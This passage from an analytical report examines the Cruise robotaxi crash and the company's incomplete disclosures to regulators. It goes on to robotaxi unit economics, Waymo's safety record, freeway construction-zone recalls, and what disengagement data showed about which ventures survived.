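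This account comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it after Cruise hired the firm to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise also hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why the car moved. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's results, the car correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the crash, and it hit her because the Nissan threw her into its path. But the car misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in its map also contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

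The Cruise crash is a better example of the reliability tail than the Tempe crash. Cruise counted it as the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. A test team could easily have rehearsed a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, but engineers may not think of another vehicle throwing a person under the car until it happens. Cruise updated the software and recalled all 950 of its cars within about a month, according to an Associated Press story (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*).

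### What Cruise showed the regulators

The first news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan hit the woman first, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. One wrote to another that the company was "under siege". They showed reporters a clip that ended before the dragging. Staff also prepared a note telling reporters that the Cruise car had stopped completely straight after the impact, not yet knowing that this was wrong.

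At 3:45am an engineer posted in a company chat channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials later that day, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise still did not correct what it had told the press. It planned to play officials a 45-second video from nine cameras and let it "speak for itself". Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud to the mayor's office, NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In all three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

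What each agency received, and what it or the prosecutors did about it, varied a good deal.

| Agency | What Cruise told or showed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video on 3 October, with a discussion of the dragging | No penalty reported |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging did not play; a copy of the full video the same day; written reports on 3 and 11 October that left the dragging out | A $1.5 million civil penalty and, from federal prosecutors, a $500,000 criminal fine |
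| California DMV | A video call on 3 October, with nothing said about the dragging; a copy of the full video on 13 October | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
| CPUC | According to Cruise's staff, an offer of the video, which it declined | A $112,500 settlement |

The DMV maintained that it had not seen the dragging and learned of it from another agency. Quinn Emanuel's investigators could not be certain which video Cruise played for the DMV on 3 October, but a later exchange suggests that officials had seen at least part of the full video. On 13 October, Cruise played them a longer recording that lacked the clearest camera angles. According to Cruise's staff, a DMV official objected and asked for the nine-camera version. Three days later, DMV and highway patrol officials told Cruise that it had misled them and should have pointed out the dragging without being asked.

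Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. That finding calls for caution. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The firm also did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge concerns the written reports, while Quinn Emanuel's defence of Cruise rests mainly on the video meetings, so the finding and the charge could both be right.

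The written reports were the clearest failure. NHTSA's form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they filed the reports of 3 and 11 October but did not describe it until the update of 3 November. By then NHTSA had held the video for a month, so Cruise gained nothing by omitting the dragging from the earlier reports.

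### Damages, penalties and permission

Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the amount of the CPUC's fine. The last row of the table below is a rough estimate based on GM's statement that ending the robotaxi business would save it more than $1 billion a year.

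| Cost | Amount | Share of GM's $10 billion investment |
|---|---|---|
| Damages to the injured woman | $8 million to $12 million | About 0.1% |
| NHTSA's civil penalty | $1.5 million | 0.015% |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | 0.005% |
| CPUC settlement | $112,500 | 0.001% |
| Fourteen months of running Cruise after the crash | More than $1.1 billion | More than 11% |

The damages and penalties come to between $10 million and $14 million, or about a thousandth of what GM had invested. Running Cruise until the closure cost GM roughly 100 times that amount. Without the crash, GM would have spent at least as much on running Cruise, and probably more, but it would have been paying for a growing service rather than a company with no driverless cars on the road and no fares.

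The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the car's behaviour raised doubts about the safety of its other cars, and because Cruise had made that safety harder to judge by not mentioning the dragging. Cruise then stopped all its driving nationwide, including with humans at the wheel. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, left, and nine others, including senior legal and safety staff, followed in December.

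The DMV's order applied only in California. Cruise could legally have kept its cars running in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, because neither Arizona nor Texas had banned them. It stopped there by choice, and by the time GM closed the business, it had gone back to driving only with humans aboard. Outside California, Cruise lacked the confidence of the public, and probably of its own board, to take the driver out again. Mark Reuss, GM's president, said it would take years to regain public trust in the technology, according to GM Authority (2024).

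The crash may also have hurt the Origin, the robotaxi without manual controls that GM shelved while waiting for an exemption. GM was already waiting before the crash. Afterwards, NHTSA could have granted the exemption only by accepting Cruise's safety evidence while investigating how Cruise's cars behaved and what Cruise had left out of its crash reports.

### Whether the crash ended Cruise

GM blamed its exit on the time and cost of growth and on a crowded market, but the crash had made both problems worse. Cruise had been expanding until October 2023, and was asking the DMV to let it run more cars when the DMV suspended its permits. Fourteen months later Cruise had no service, while Waymo had kept carrying passengers in San Francisco. GM would have had to pay to rebuild the business in a harder market.

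Cruise's survival for more than a year after the crash is also weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems, because GM had reason to wait and see whether it could repair the damage. It sent in its own managers and put cars back on the road with humans aboard. It also learned how closely the government would monitor Cruise. The September 2024 agreement with NHTSA required Cruise to report on its driving every 90 days for at least two years, and the November agreement with prosecutors required it to run a safety compliance programme for three years. GM withdrew the following month. It may have been planning to withdraw anyway, but the timing is consistent with GM having waited to see the terms and then decided they weren't worth accepting.

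Under the backer's decision rule, the crash lengthened the wait for a payoff and made one less likely, while most of the costs continued. Cruise was already expensive, and GM might have tired of the cost in a few more years even without a crash. But among the five ventures, the case that lost trust was the binding constraint is strongest for Cruise, because it had driverless cars, paying passengers and a committed owner until the crash. The case is much weaker for ATG, which had no driverless cars or customers to lose.

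It is harder to judge whether Cruise could have saved itself by telling the DMV everything on the first day. The dragging was alarming enough that the DMV might have suspended the permits anyway, and its order cites the car's behaviour as a separate ground. Its officials seem to have grasped the dragging and the omission at about the same time, so their reaction doesn't show which mattered more. On 16 October, after the angry meeting, a DMV official told Cruise that the department wanted to close out the incident before moving on to the plan for more cars. At least one official therefore still expected Cruise to expand two weeks after the crash, which is some evidence that full disclosure could have saved it.

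The damages were small beside GM's investment, but they would be large if such crashes kept happening. A settlement of $8 million to $12 million, spread over the five million miles Cruise had driven, comes to between $1.60 and $2.40 a mile, a large part of an ordinary taxi fare. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single crash. The true rate could plausibly be as low as one crash in 200 million miles or as high as one in 900,000, so at $10 million a crash, the cost could be anywhere from about 5 cents to about $11 a mile.

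## Could a working robotaxi service pay for itself?

Better engineering could have saved Argo or Cruise only if a reliable robotaxi can earn more than it costs to run. If it can't, expanding to more cities would have added to Ford's and GM's losses, even with a flawless driving system. Farley raised that possibility when Ford closed Argo. Waymo has since grown large enough for outsiders to estimate a robotaxi's revenue and costs, though they have to guess some of the numbers.

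### What one car earns and costs

How many rides a car gives each day matters a great deal, because the car and its parking space cost the same whether or not anyone rides. The CPUC recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Dividing the daily rides by 2,100 cars gives about 24 rides per car per day. The true figure is probably lower, because both fleet estimates are minimums and leave out the few dozen cars in San Diego.

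Herger's estimate of about 4 million rides a month nationwide would mean roughly 35 rides per car per day, but he seems to have counted the whole state's rides as the Bay Area's. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week with about 4,000 cars, or about 18 rides per car per day.

The cars also travel much further than their passengers do. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California cars drove 33.3 million miles to give 4.08 million rides. They drove about 8.2 miles per ride, while the average passenger travelled 4.25 miles.

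The table combines these ride and mileage figures with invented prices and costs, so it shows how the calculation works but does not estimate Waymo's actual profit. Both columns assume a $20 fare and a car that lasts five years. Interest is 10% a year on half the car's price, which is roughly the average amount still owed.

| Per car, per day | Hopeful assumptions | Sceptical assumptions |
|---|---|---|
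| Rides | 24 (California, September) | 18 (all cities) |
| Miles driven | 196 | 147 |
| Fares | $480 | $360 |
| Car and interest | $68 ($100,000 car) | $137 ($200,000 car) |
| Charging, tyres and repairs | $39 ($0.20 a mile) | $44 ($0.30 a mile) |
| Insurance and claims | $39 ($0.20 a mile) | $59 ($0.40 a mile) |
| Cleaning and depot | $60 | $120 |
| Remote assistance | $18 ($0.09 a mile) | $13 ($0.09 a mile) |
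| Left over | +$256 | −$13 |

Alphabet's accounts allow a rough check on the fare. Alphabet includes Waymo in Other Bets, a division that also sells internet service. The division's third-quarter revenue rose 8% from a year earlier, or about $28 million, to $372 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo's quarterly rides in California grew by about 1.4 million. If nothing else in the division had changed, each additional ride would have brought in about $20. The true figure would be lower because Waymo also grew outside California, but it could be higher if the internet business shrank.

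To find how many rides a car needs to break even, let F be the daily costs that don't depend on distance (the car, interest, cleaning and depot), p the fare, v the cost of driving one mile, and m the miles driven per ride, empty ones included. Each ride contributes p − v × m towards the fixed costs, so the car breaks even at

R = F / (p − v × m)

rides a day. The hopeful car needs 8 and the sceptical one needs 19. Waymo's national average of about 18 lies between them, so the answer depends on prices and costs that outsiders don't know. If the sceptical car cost $100,000 instead of $200,000, for example, its daily loss of $13 would become a profit of about $55.

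Even in the optimistic case, a safety driver paid $20 an hour for 16 hours would cost $320 a day and turn the $256 surplus into a $64 loss. A company still testing with staff in its cars therefore can't learn much from fares about its eventual profits.

Crashes could also use up most of a robotaxi's fares. Cruise's settlement works out to $1.60 to $2.40 a mile. At that rate, a car driving 196 miles a day would incur $314 to $470 in settlement costs and earn $480 in fares. One crash is thin evidence, but it suggests that a robotaxi can't be profitable unless serious injuries are rare.

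### Empty miles

Empty miles, which a robotaxi drives with no passenger aboard, raise the fare that the company has to charge. Let c be the cost of a mile with every expense included, and s the share of miles with a passenger. A car that drives M miles costs c × M and carries passengers for s × M miles, so the break-even fare per passenger mile is

f = c / s

A robotaxi that always carried a passenger could break even by charging its cost per mile, but one that drives half its miles empty has to charge twice that.

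According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were empty in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. At the same cost per mile, that increase alone would raise the break-even fare by 13%. At the third-quarter share of empty miles, the table's optimistic estimate of $1.15 a mile gives a break-even fare of $2.20 per passenger mile. The sceptical estimate of $2.54 a mile gives $4.87, slightly more than the $4.71 per mile that a $20 fare brings in over 4.25 miles.

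The formula overstates what a company would save by parking a car instead of driving it empty, because c includes the car and the depot, which cost the same when the car is parked. One more empty mile costs the car in the hopeful case only about 49 cents. If it gave the same 24 rides without any of its 94 empty miles, it would save about $46 a day, a fifth of its costs. The larger loss is the time it could have spent carrying passengers, who would have paid about 22 more fares, or $440, over those 94 miles. No taxi could fill all of those miles, since it has to get from one passenger to the next, and filling even some of them would take more customers.

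The share of Waymo's California miles driven with a passenger rose from 45% to around 58% as the service matured, then fell to about 52% in the third quarter. Total miles grew by 18% over the previous quarter while rides fell by 3%, and about 4.3 million of the 5.1 million additional miles were empty.

Hubbard suggests three possible reasons. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, it may have been moving cars to prepare for new areas, or its cars may have been poorly distributed after it suspended freeway driving for more than two months. The last two would be temporary. In August the CPUC approved a larger service area, and the number of counties in Waymo's filing went from five to 18. Waymo resumed freeway driving at the end of July, and its weekly rides in the state rose from about 288,000 in July and August to about 357,000 in September.

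A more worrying possibility is that Waymo's fleet is growing faster than demand. Weekly rides in September were only 8% above the April peak, although Waymo kept adding cars. Nationally, rides per car have also barely changed. In February, Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week with 3,000 cars, or 19 per car per day, compared with about 18 in October.

### Remote assistants and depot workers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Starsky had hoped for one remote driver per 20 trucks. Karpathy argued that Waymo had moved its human supervisors out of sight without removing them, but the company can still save on labour because it doesn't need one for each car.

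One assistant can cover many cars because a car sends a request only when it needs help. According to Futurism, Waymo told Congress that its system can use or reject an assistant's advice. At an assumed $30 an hour, staffing 70 posts around the clock would cost about $353,000 a week. Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week, so that is about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. The actual cost may be lower because about half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

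In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and none of them said, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The CPUC's data give a partial answer for California, where Hubbard counts 161,824 third-quarter stops in which the remote team helped a car, about four for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so miles driven without passengers also add to the remote team's work.

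At that rate, 4 million miles a week would produce about 20,000 stops. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 36 minutes per stop. Few stops can need that long, so the assistants probably either spend much of their time waiting or answer many requests that don't count as stops. If they are mostly waiting, Waymo could add cars without hiring assistants in proportion. However, this calculation applies California's rate to the worldwide fleet, whose rate may differ.

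Depots probably need more labour than the remote centres do. Someone has to vacuum the cars and plug them in, as Stumpf points out, and there is no driver to tidy up between fares. A Waymo depot worker told Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, that the job involves cleaning up a lot of excrement. Waymo's 70 assistants do not include these workers. The table's hopeful column allows $60 per car per day for cleaning and the depot. Two hours of work at $30 an hour would use all of that, leaving nothing for rent.

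### From one car to a whole company

For a robotaxi service to pay for itself, its cars must earn enough to cover their own costs and the cost of the engineers who developed them. Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, made an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. That loss also includes Alphabet's other ventures and Waymo's spending on research and preparations for new cities, so it is consistent with either column of the table.

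If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars earned the hopeful column's surplus of $256 every day, the total would be about $94 million a quarter, which would offset only a small part of that loss. Closing the rest of the gap at that rate would take about 83,000 more cars. Waymo would need fewer if other ventures account for much of the loss, but it would also need more engineers and city launches to grow that large.

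GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by ending Cruise's robotaxi business. The same arithmetic suggests that, at $256 a car a day, Cruise would have needed about 11,000 more cars to cover that cost, when it had 950. At $100,000 each, the cars would have cost about $1.1 billion, which is small compared with the $10 billion GM had already invested. Finding customers would have been harder. At 24 rides a day, 11,000 cars would give about 1.8 million rides a week, and Cruise gave up to 10,000 a week at its busiest.

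Even if each robotaxi could have been profitable, GM would have had to pay for years of expansion before the business as a whole made a profit. Ford was even further from making a profit, since Argo had no paying driverless service. Better technology would have shortened the wait for profit, but these companies also needed a backer willing to fund a fleet several times larger than any that existed at the time.

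### Waymo's borrowing and its plan for 20,000 cars

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that Waymo had so few cars because they were "not economical". He was counting the capital spent on the whole operation as well as the running costs, and expected that making it profitable would be "a slog". A year later Waymo planned to grow much faster. It wanted 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from 4,000 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026), and 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, 2026). Hyundai has said it will make tens of thousands of cars for Waymo.

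Waymo knows its costs, so the plan is some evidence that it expects each car to make money. A company that loses money on every ride would normally lose more by buying more cars. But Uber expanded for years at a loss to win customers, and Waymo may be doing the same. Or it may expect cheaper vehicles and computing to make the service profitable later. In August, Waymo announced that it had built its own chip for its robotaxis.

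The plan also depends on demand. Waymo now gives a little over half a million rides a week. With 20,000 cars, it would need about 1.1 million a week to break even on the hopeful assumptions and about 2.7 million on the sceptical ones. If the fleet grew fivefold while rides only doubled, each car would give about seven rides a day, too few to cover its costs even on the hopeful assumptions. New cities will bring new customers, but Waymo may also have to lower its fares to keep that many cars busy.

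Investors have given Waymo plenty of money to try. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion round in February at a valuation of $126 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet was expected to put in $13 billion, which would leave only about $3 billion from outsiders. The valuation is therefore weaker evidence of outside opinion than it appears.

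Waymo's October loan is more informative, since lenders don't share in the profits and care mainly about being repaid. Waymo first sought $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Octus' *Waymo seeking up to $3B from private lenders to fuel growth*, and ended up borrowing $5 billion from 13 lenders. They charged 5.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Dina (2026), *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. That premium alone costs Waymo about $260 million a year. The lenders would presumably have charged much less if Alphabet had guaranteed the debt, so they seem to have accepted some risk on Waymo itself.

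The lenders still didn't need to believe that robotaxis are profitable, because Waymo had raised $16 billion eight months earlier and they could reasonably expect Alphabet to rescue a company it had just funded. A source told Octus that Waymo was EBITDA-negative, meaning it loses money even before interest, tax and the falling value of its cars. That loss includes research spending, so it doesn't show whether a ride makes money either. The loan suggests that buying cars is not Waymo's main difficulty. Sixteen thousand more would cost $3.2 billion even at $200,000 each.

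Waymo's accounts for one established city, such as Phoenix or San Francisco, would answer most of the question if they gave the average fare per passenger mile and the full cost of providing that mile, including depreciation, insurance, depots and remote staff, but not research. Neither figure is public, because Alphabet doesn't report Waymo separately. If the fare stayed above the cost for several quarters, Farley's doubt about the business model would be hard to maintain, and Argo and Cruise would seem to have closed too early. If the cost were still higher after years of service in the same city, Ford and GM were probably right to stop, even if their cars might eventually have driven well.

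## What the companies that kept going show about the causes

Waymo is still selling robotaxi rides and Cruise isn't, whether or not the business can pay for itself yet. From August 2023 both companies could charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, and both answered to the same two state agencies. Sixteen months later GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, while Waymo was adding cities. California's rules and the general state of the technology can't explain that difference alone, because they applied to both companies. The explanation has to include something that differed between the two, such as how well their cars drove, how they dealt with a crash, or who funded them.

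### Waymo's expansion and its crash record

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) counts 15 cities with Waymo service in November 2026. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counts 13 operating areas, perhaps because some areas include more than one city.

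By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. Roughly 50 million came in the last three months, as many as in the four years from 2021 to 2024. Waymo compares its crashes over the whole distance with the number average human drivers would have had.

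| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

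Waymo counts every injury crash in the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and total mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. It also weights that rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

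Without the first correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The second correction is incomplete because Waymo has no mileage data by time of day and can't allow for the higher crash rate late at night. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller.

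IIHS checked the claim independently. Its researchers read the reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo had 4% more, though on few miles. So the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong, but their advantage in minor collisions is smaller and less certain.

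Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by a system it no longer uses. The objection is fair for any single version, but the reductions have held steady as the fleet has grown. Quartz (2026) reported 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 82% fewer airbag deployments over the 220 million miles to March, the same percentages as over the 271 million to June. Quartz also notes analysts' complaint that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures can't be applied to places it hasn't prepared.

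Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is less deadly than human drivers. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Although the Waymo could not have prevented the crash, the usual counting rules include it as a vehicle in a fatal crash, so Waymo's miles have not been free of deaths. Injuries are a better guide for now because there are enough of them to compare.

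### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's worst trouble in 2026 came on freeways, which its comparison leaves out. It had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Engineers had long considered freeways the easy part of driving, and Starsky had built its whole plan on them. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts now wonder why freeways seem to be the hardest part.

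Nearly all the failures involved cars driving into closed parts of freeways. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

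That explanation suggests why freeways are hard. On a city street, a car that is unsure what to do can slow down and stop at little risk. At freeway speed, stopping in a live lane is dangerous, so the software has to weigh that danger against other hazards within seconds, and it sometimes chose the closed lane.

Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher among hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. All the affected vehicles had the update by 29 June, and a month later Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported that passengers could ride on freeways again.

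The fix did not solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one incident, on 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and video of it spread widely.

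On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public six days later (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). By then Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though it kept testing there with specialists at the wheel. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions" (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet on 19 November and has no remedy yet beyond keeping them off freeways.

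None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, and they were rare. Waymo drives at least 4 million miles a week, or about 23 million between 1 October and 9 November, so 11 incidents is about one every 2 million miles on all roads. At that rate, Waymo's fleet had about two such failures a week, while a test fleet driving 10,000 miles a week would have one about every four years. A company with a small fleet can therefore believe it has solved a problem that a larger fleet would quickly expose, which makes Argo's clean months in Miami and Austin hard to interpret.

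The incidents also came in clusters. Five cars failed in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area, because every car ran the same software and met the same closure. Human drivers' mistakes are more independent, and the mileage calculations for proving safety assume independent failures. When cars share a fault, a clean record over many miles is weaker evidence of safety than those calculations imply, because a single unfamiliar closure can cause every car that reaches it to fail.

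In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses' lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Most of the known violations happened after the update meant to fix this, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Another recall covered cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Seventeen years after the project began, Waymo's cars evidently still sometimes fail in situations that a person would handle without thinking, such as passing school buses and roadworks.

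### Why Waymo survived what Cruise did not

Waymo still carries passengers on city streets despite a freeway ban, several recalls and federal investigations. The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations in 2023 but barred Waymo only from freeways. One reason is the severity of Cruise's crash, in which its car dragged a woman along the street. Another may be Waymo's candour. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that Waymo had contacted NHTSA the same day. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, but Waymo kept its permits.

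Waymo's cars also seem to have driven better. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo from 2021 to 2024, 50 for Cruise, and 20 for Zoox and the other companies. It could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because companies don't have to publish their mileage and only Waymo does. But Cruise's own figure of about five million driverless miles allows a rough estimate. About 106 of the 159 crashes happened in driverless operation, and 64 of those were Waymo's. Even if all 20 crashes at the smaller companies were driverless, that leaves about 22 for Cruise, or roughly four per million miles.

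Cruise's driverless cars had 4.4 crashes per million miles and Waymo's had 1.3, while human drivers in Waymo's cities had about 4. The comparison is unfair to Cruise because it drove mostly in San Francisco, where Waymo's lead over human drivers was much smaller. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that Cruise's cars drove about as well as people and Waymo's drove better.

Bad luck may still have mattered more for the crash that ended Cruise. By its own count, Cruise had had one crash that injured a pedestrian in five million miles. Waymo has had seven such crashes in 271 million miles, or one every 39 million. Over the distance Cruise had driven, a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have had about a 12% chance of at least one, and average human drivers would have averaged between one and two. So Cruise's record with pedestrians was compatible with a very good system as well as a mediocre one,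 though luck does not explain what the company did in the days after the crash.

Waymo's owner, Alphabet, was also much more profitable than Cruise's owner, GM. In 2024 Alphabet earned about $100 billion and GM about $6 billion. Cruise cost more than $1 billion a year, which was about a sixth of GM's profit but would have been about a hundredth of Alphabet's.

Explaining Waymo's survival by Alphabet's patience is circular if the only evidence of that patience is that Waymo survived. But the size of Waymo's costs relative to Alphabet's profit also supports the explanation, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. So does Alphabet's record before the outcome was known, since it paid for 11 years of work before the public could take a driverless ride. Ford and Uber each waited about five years, for Argo and ATG respectively.

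### Disengagements as a measure of capability

An outsider trying to predict in 2019 which companies would survive might have used the disengagement reports that California requires from companies testing on its roads. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019 by Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI, a robotaxi developer that works mainly in China.

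A raw count would be misleading because a company that drives more has more disengagements. Pan and colleagues therefore model the count for company m in month t as a random number with mean

x × exp(α + β × t)

where x is the miles the company drove that month, α sets its starting rate and β the trend. If β is negative, the company is having fewer disengagements per mile as time passes, and exp(β) is the factor by which the rate changes each month.

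The simplest version of this model, a Poisson regression, assumes that monthly counts scatter around their mean only as much as independent random events would. Waymo's and Pony AI's counts scattered two to three times as much, perhaps because the companies changed routes or had disengagements in clusters. Pan and colleagues widened the margins of error to allow for this. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly before the adjustment, but afterwards they could not distinguish the fall from no change.

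| Company | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Monthly change in rate | Clear trend? | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 12,000 | −2% | No | Driverless service in 13 to 15 areas |
| Cruise | 154 | 8,300 | −7% | Yes | Robotaxis closed in 2024 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 4,400 | −14% | Yes | Driverless service in Chinese cities |
| Zoox | 58 | 1,700 | +1% | No | Exemption to deploy 2,500 vehicles a year |

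These numbers would have predicted survival poorly. The company that closed had the second-best rate, and that rate was falling by 7% a month, which would cut it by 58% in a year if it lasted. Zoox had the worst rate, about seven times Waymo's, and showed no sign of improvement, though its trend is uncertain because it had driven only about 100,000 miles. Amazon bought Zoox the next year and kept it going.

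Disengagement counts are also a weak measure because they depend on when a person decides to take over. A cautious test driver records more disengagements, and a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts isn't counted. The companies also chose their own routes. Pan and colleagues warn against mixing disengagements with crashes, which are rarer and more serious, and their monthly totals hide differences between individual cars. ATG's internal figure for 2017 seems 15,000 times worse than Waymo's, but it included minor takeovers, while California asks only for those caused by a technical failure or a safety concern.

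The data also stop in 2019, before any of the four companies had a driverless service open to the public. They measure how often a supervised car handed control to a human, which is weak evidence of how a driverless car would respond to a woman under its wheels or a line of cones.

### Where the closed ventures' people went

Several engineers continued the same work elsewhere after their ventures closed, which suggests that the technology was not a dead end. After buying ATG from Uber, Aurora concentrated on trucks. In the spring of 2025, about ten years after Uber set up ATG and more than four years after Uber sold it, Aurora began hauling freight for paying customers between Dallas and Houston in trucks driven by its own system. Uber Freight, Uber's logistics arm, was one of its first customers.

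Weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which builds the trucks. Aurora said the observer would not drive, but a person in that seat could take control, so this was a step back from driverless operation. By January 2026, Aurora reported about 250,000 miles with its system driving alone, less than a thousandth of Waymo's total, and no collision that it blamed on the system. Having no such collisions over that distance rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every 83,000 miles.

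Aurora's survival is some evidence for the financial explanation. It went public in November 2021 and raised about $1 billion, months before the market for such shares collapsed. Argo never went public. But Embark went public the same month as Aurora and still closed, so a well-timed listing alone was not enough.

Within a year of Argo's closure, its founders, Salesky and Rander, started Stack AV to build self-driving trucks with money from SoftBank. The new funding suggests that investors still had faith in Argo's people but had been put off by the cost and slow progress of a city robotaxi service. The founders moved to highway freight, where a company can begin with a few routes between depots instead of a whole city.

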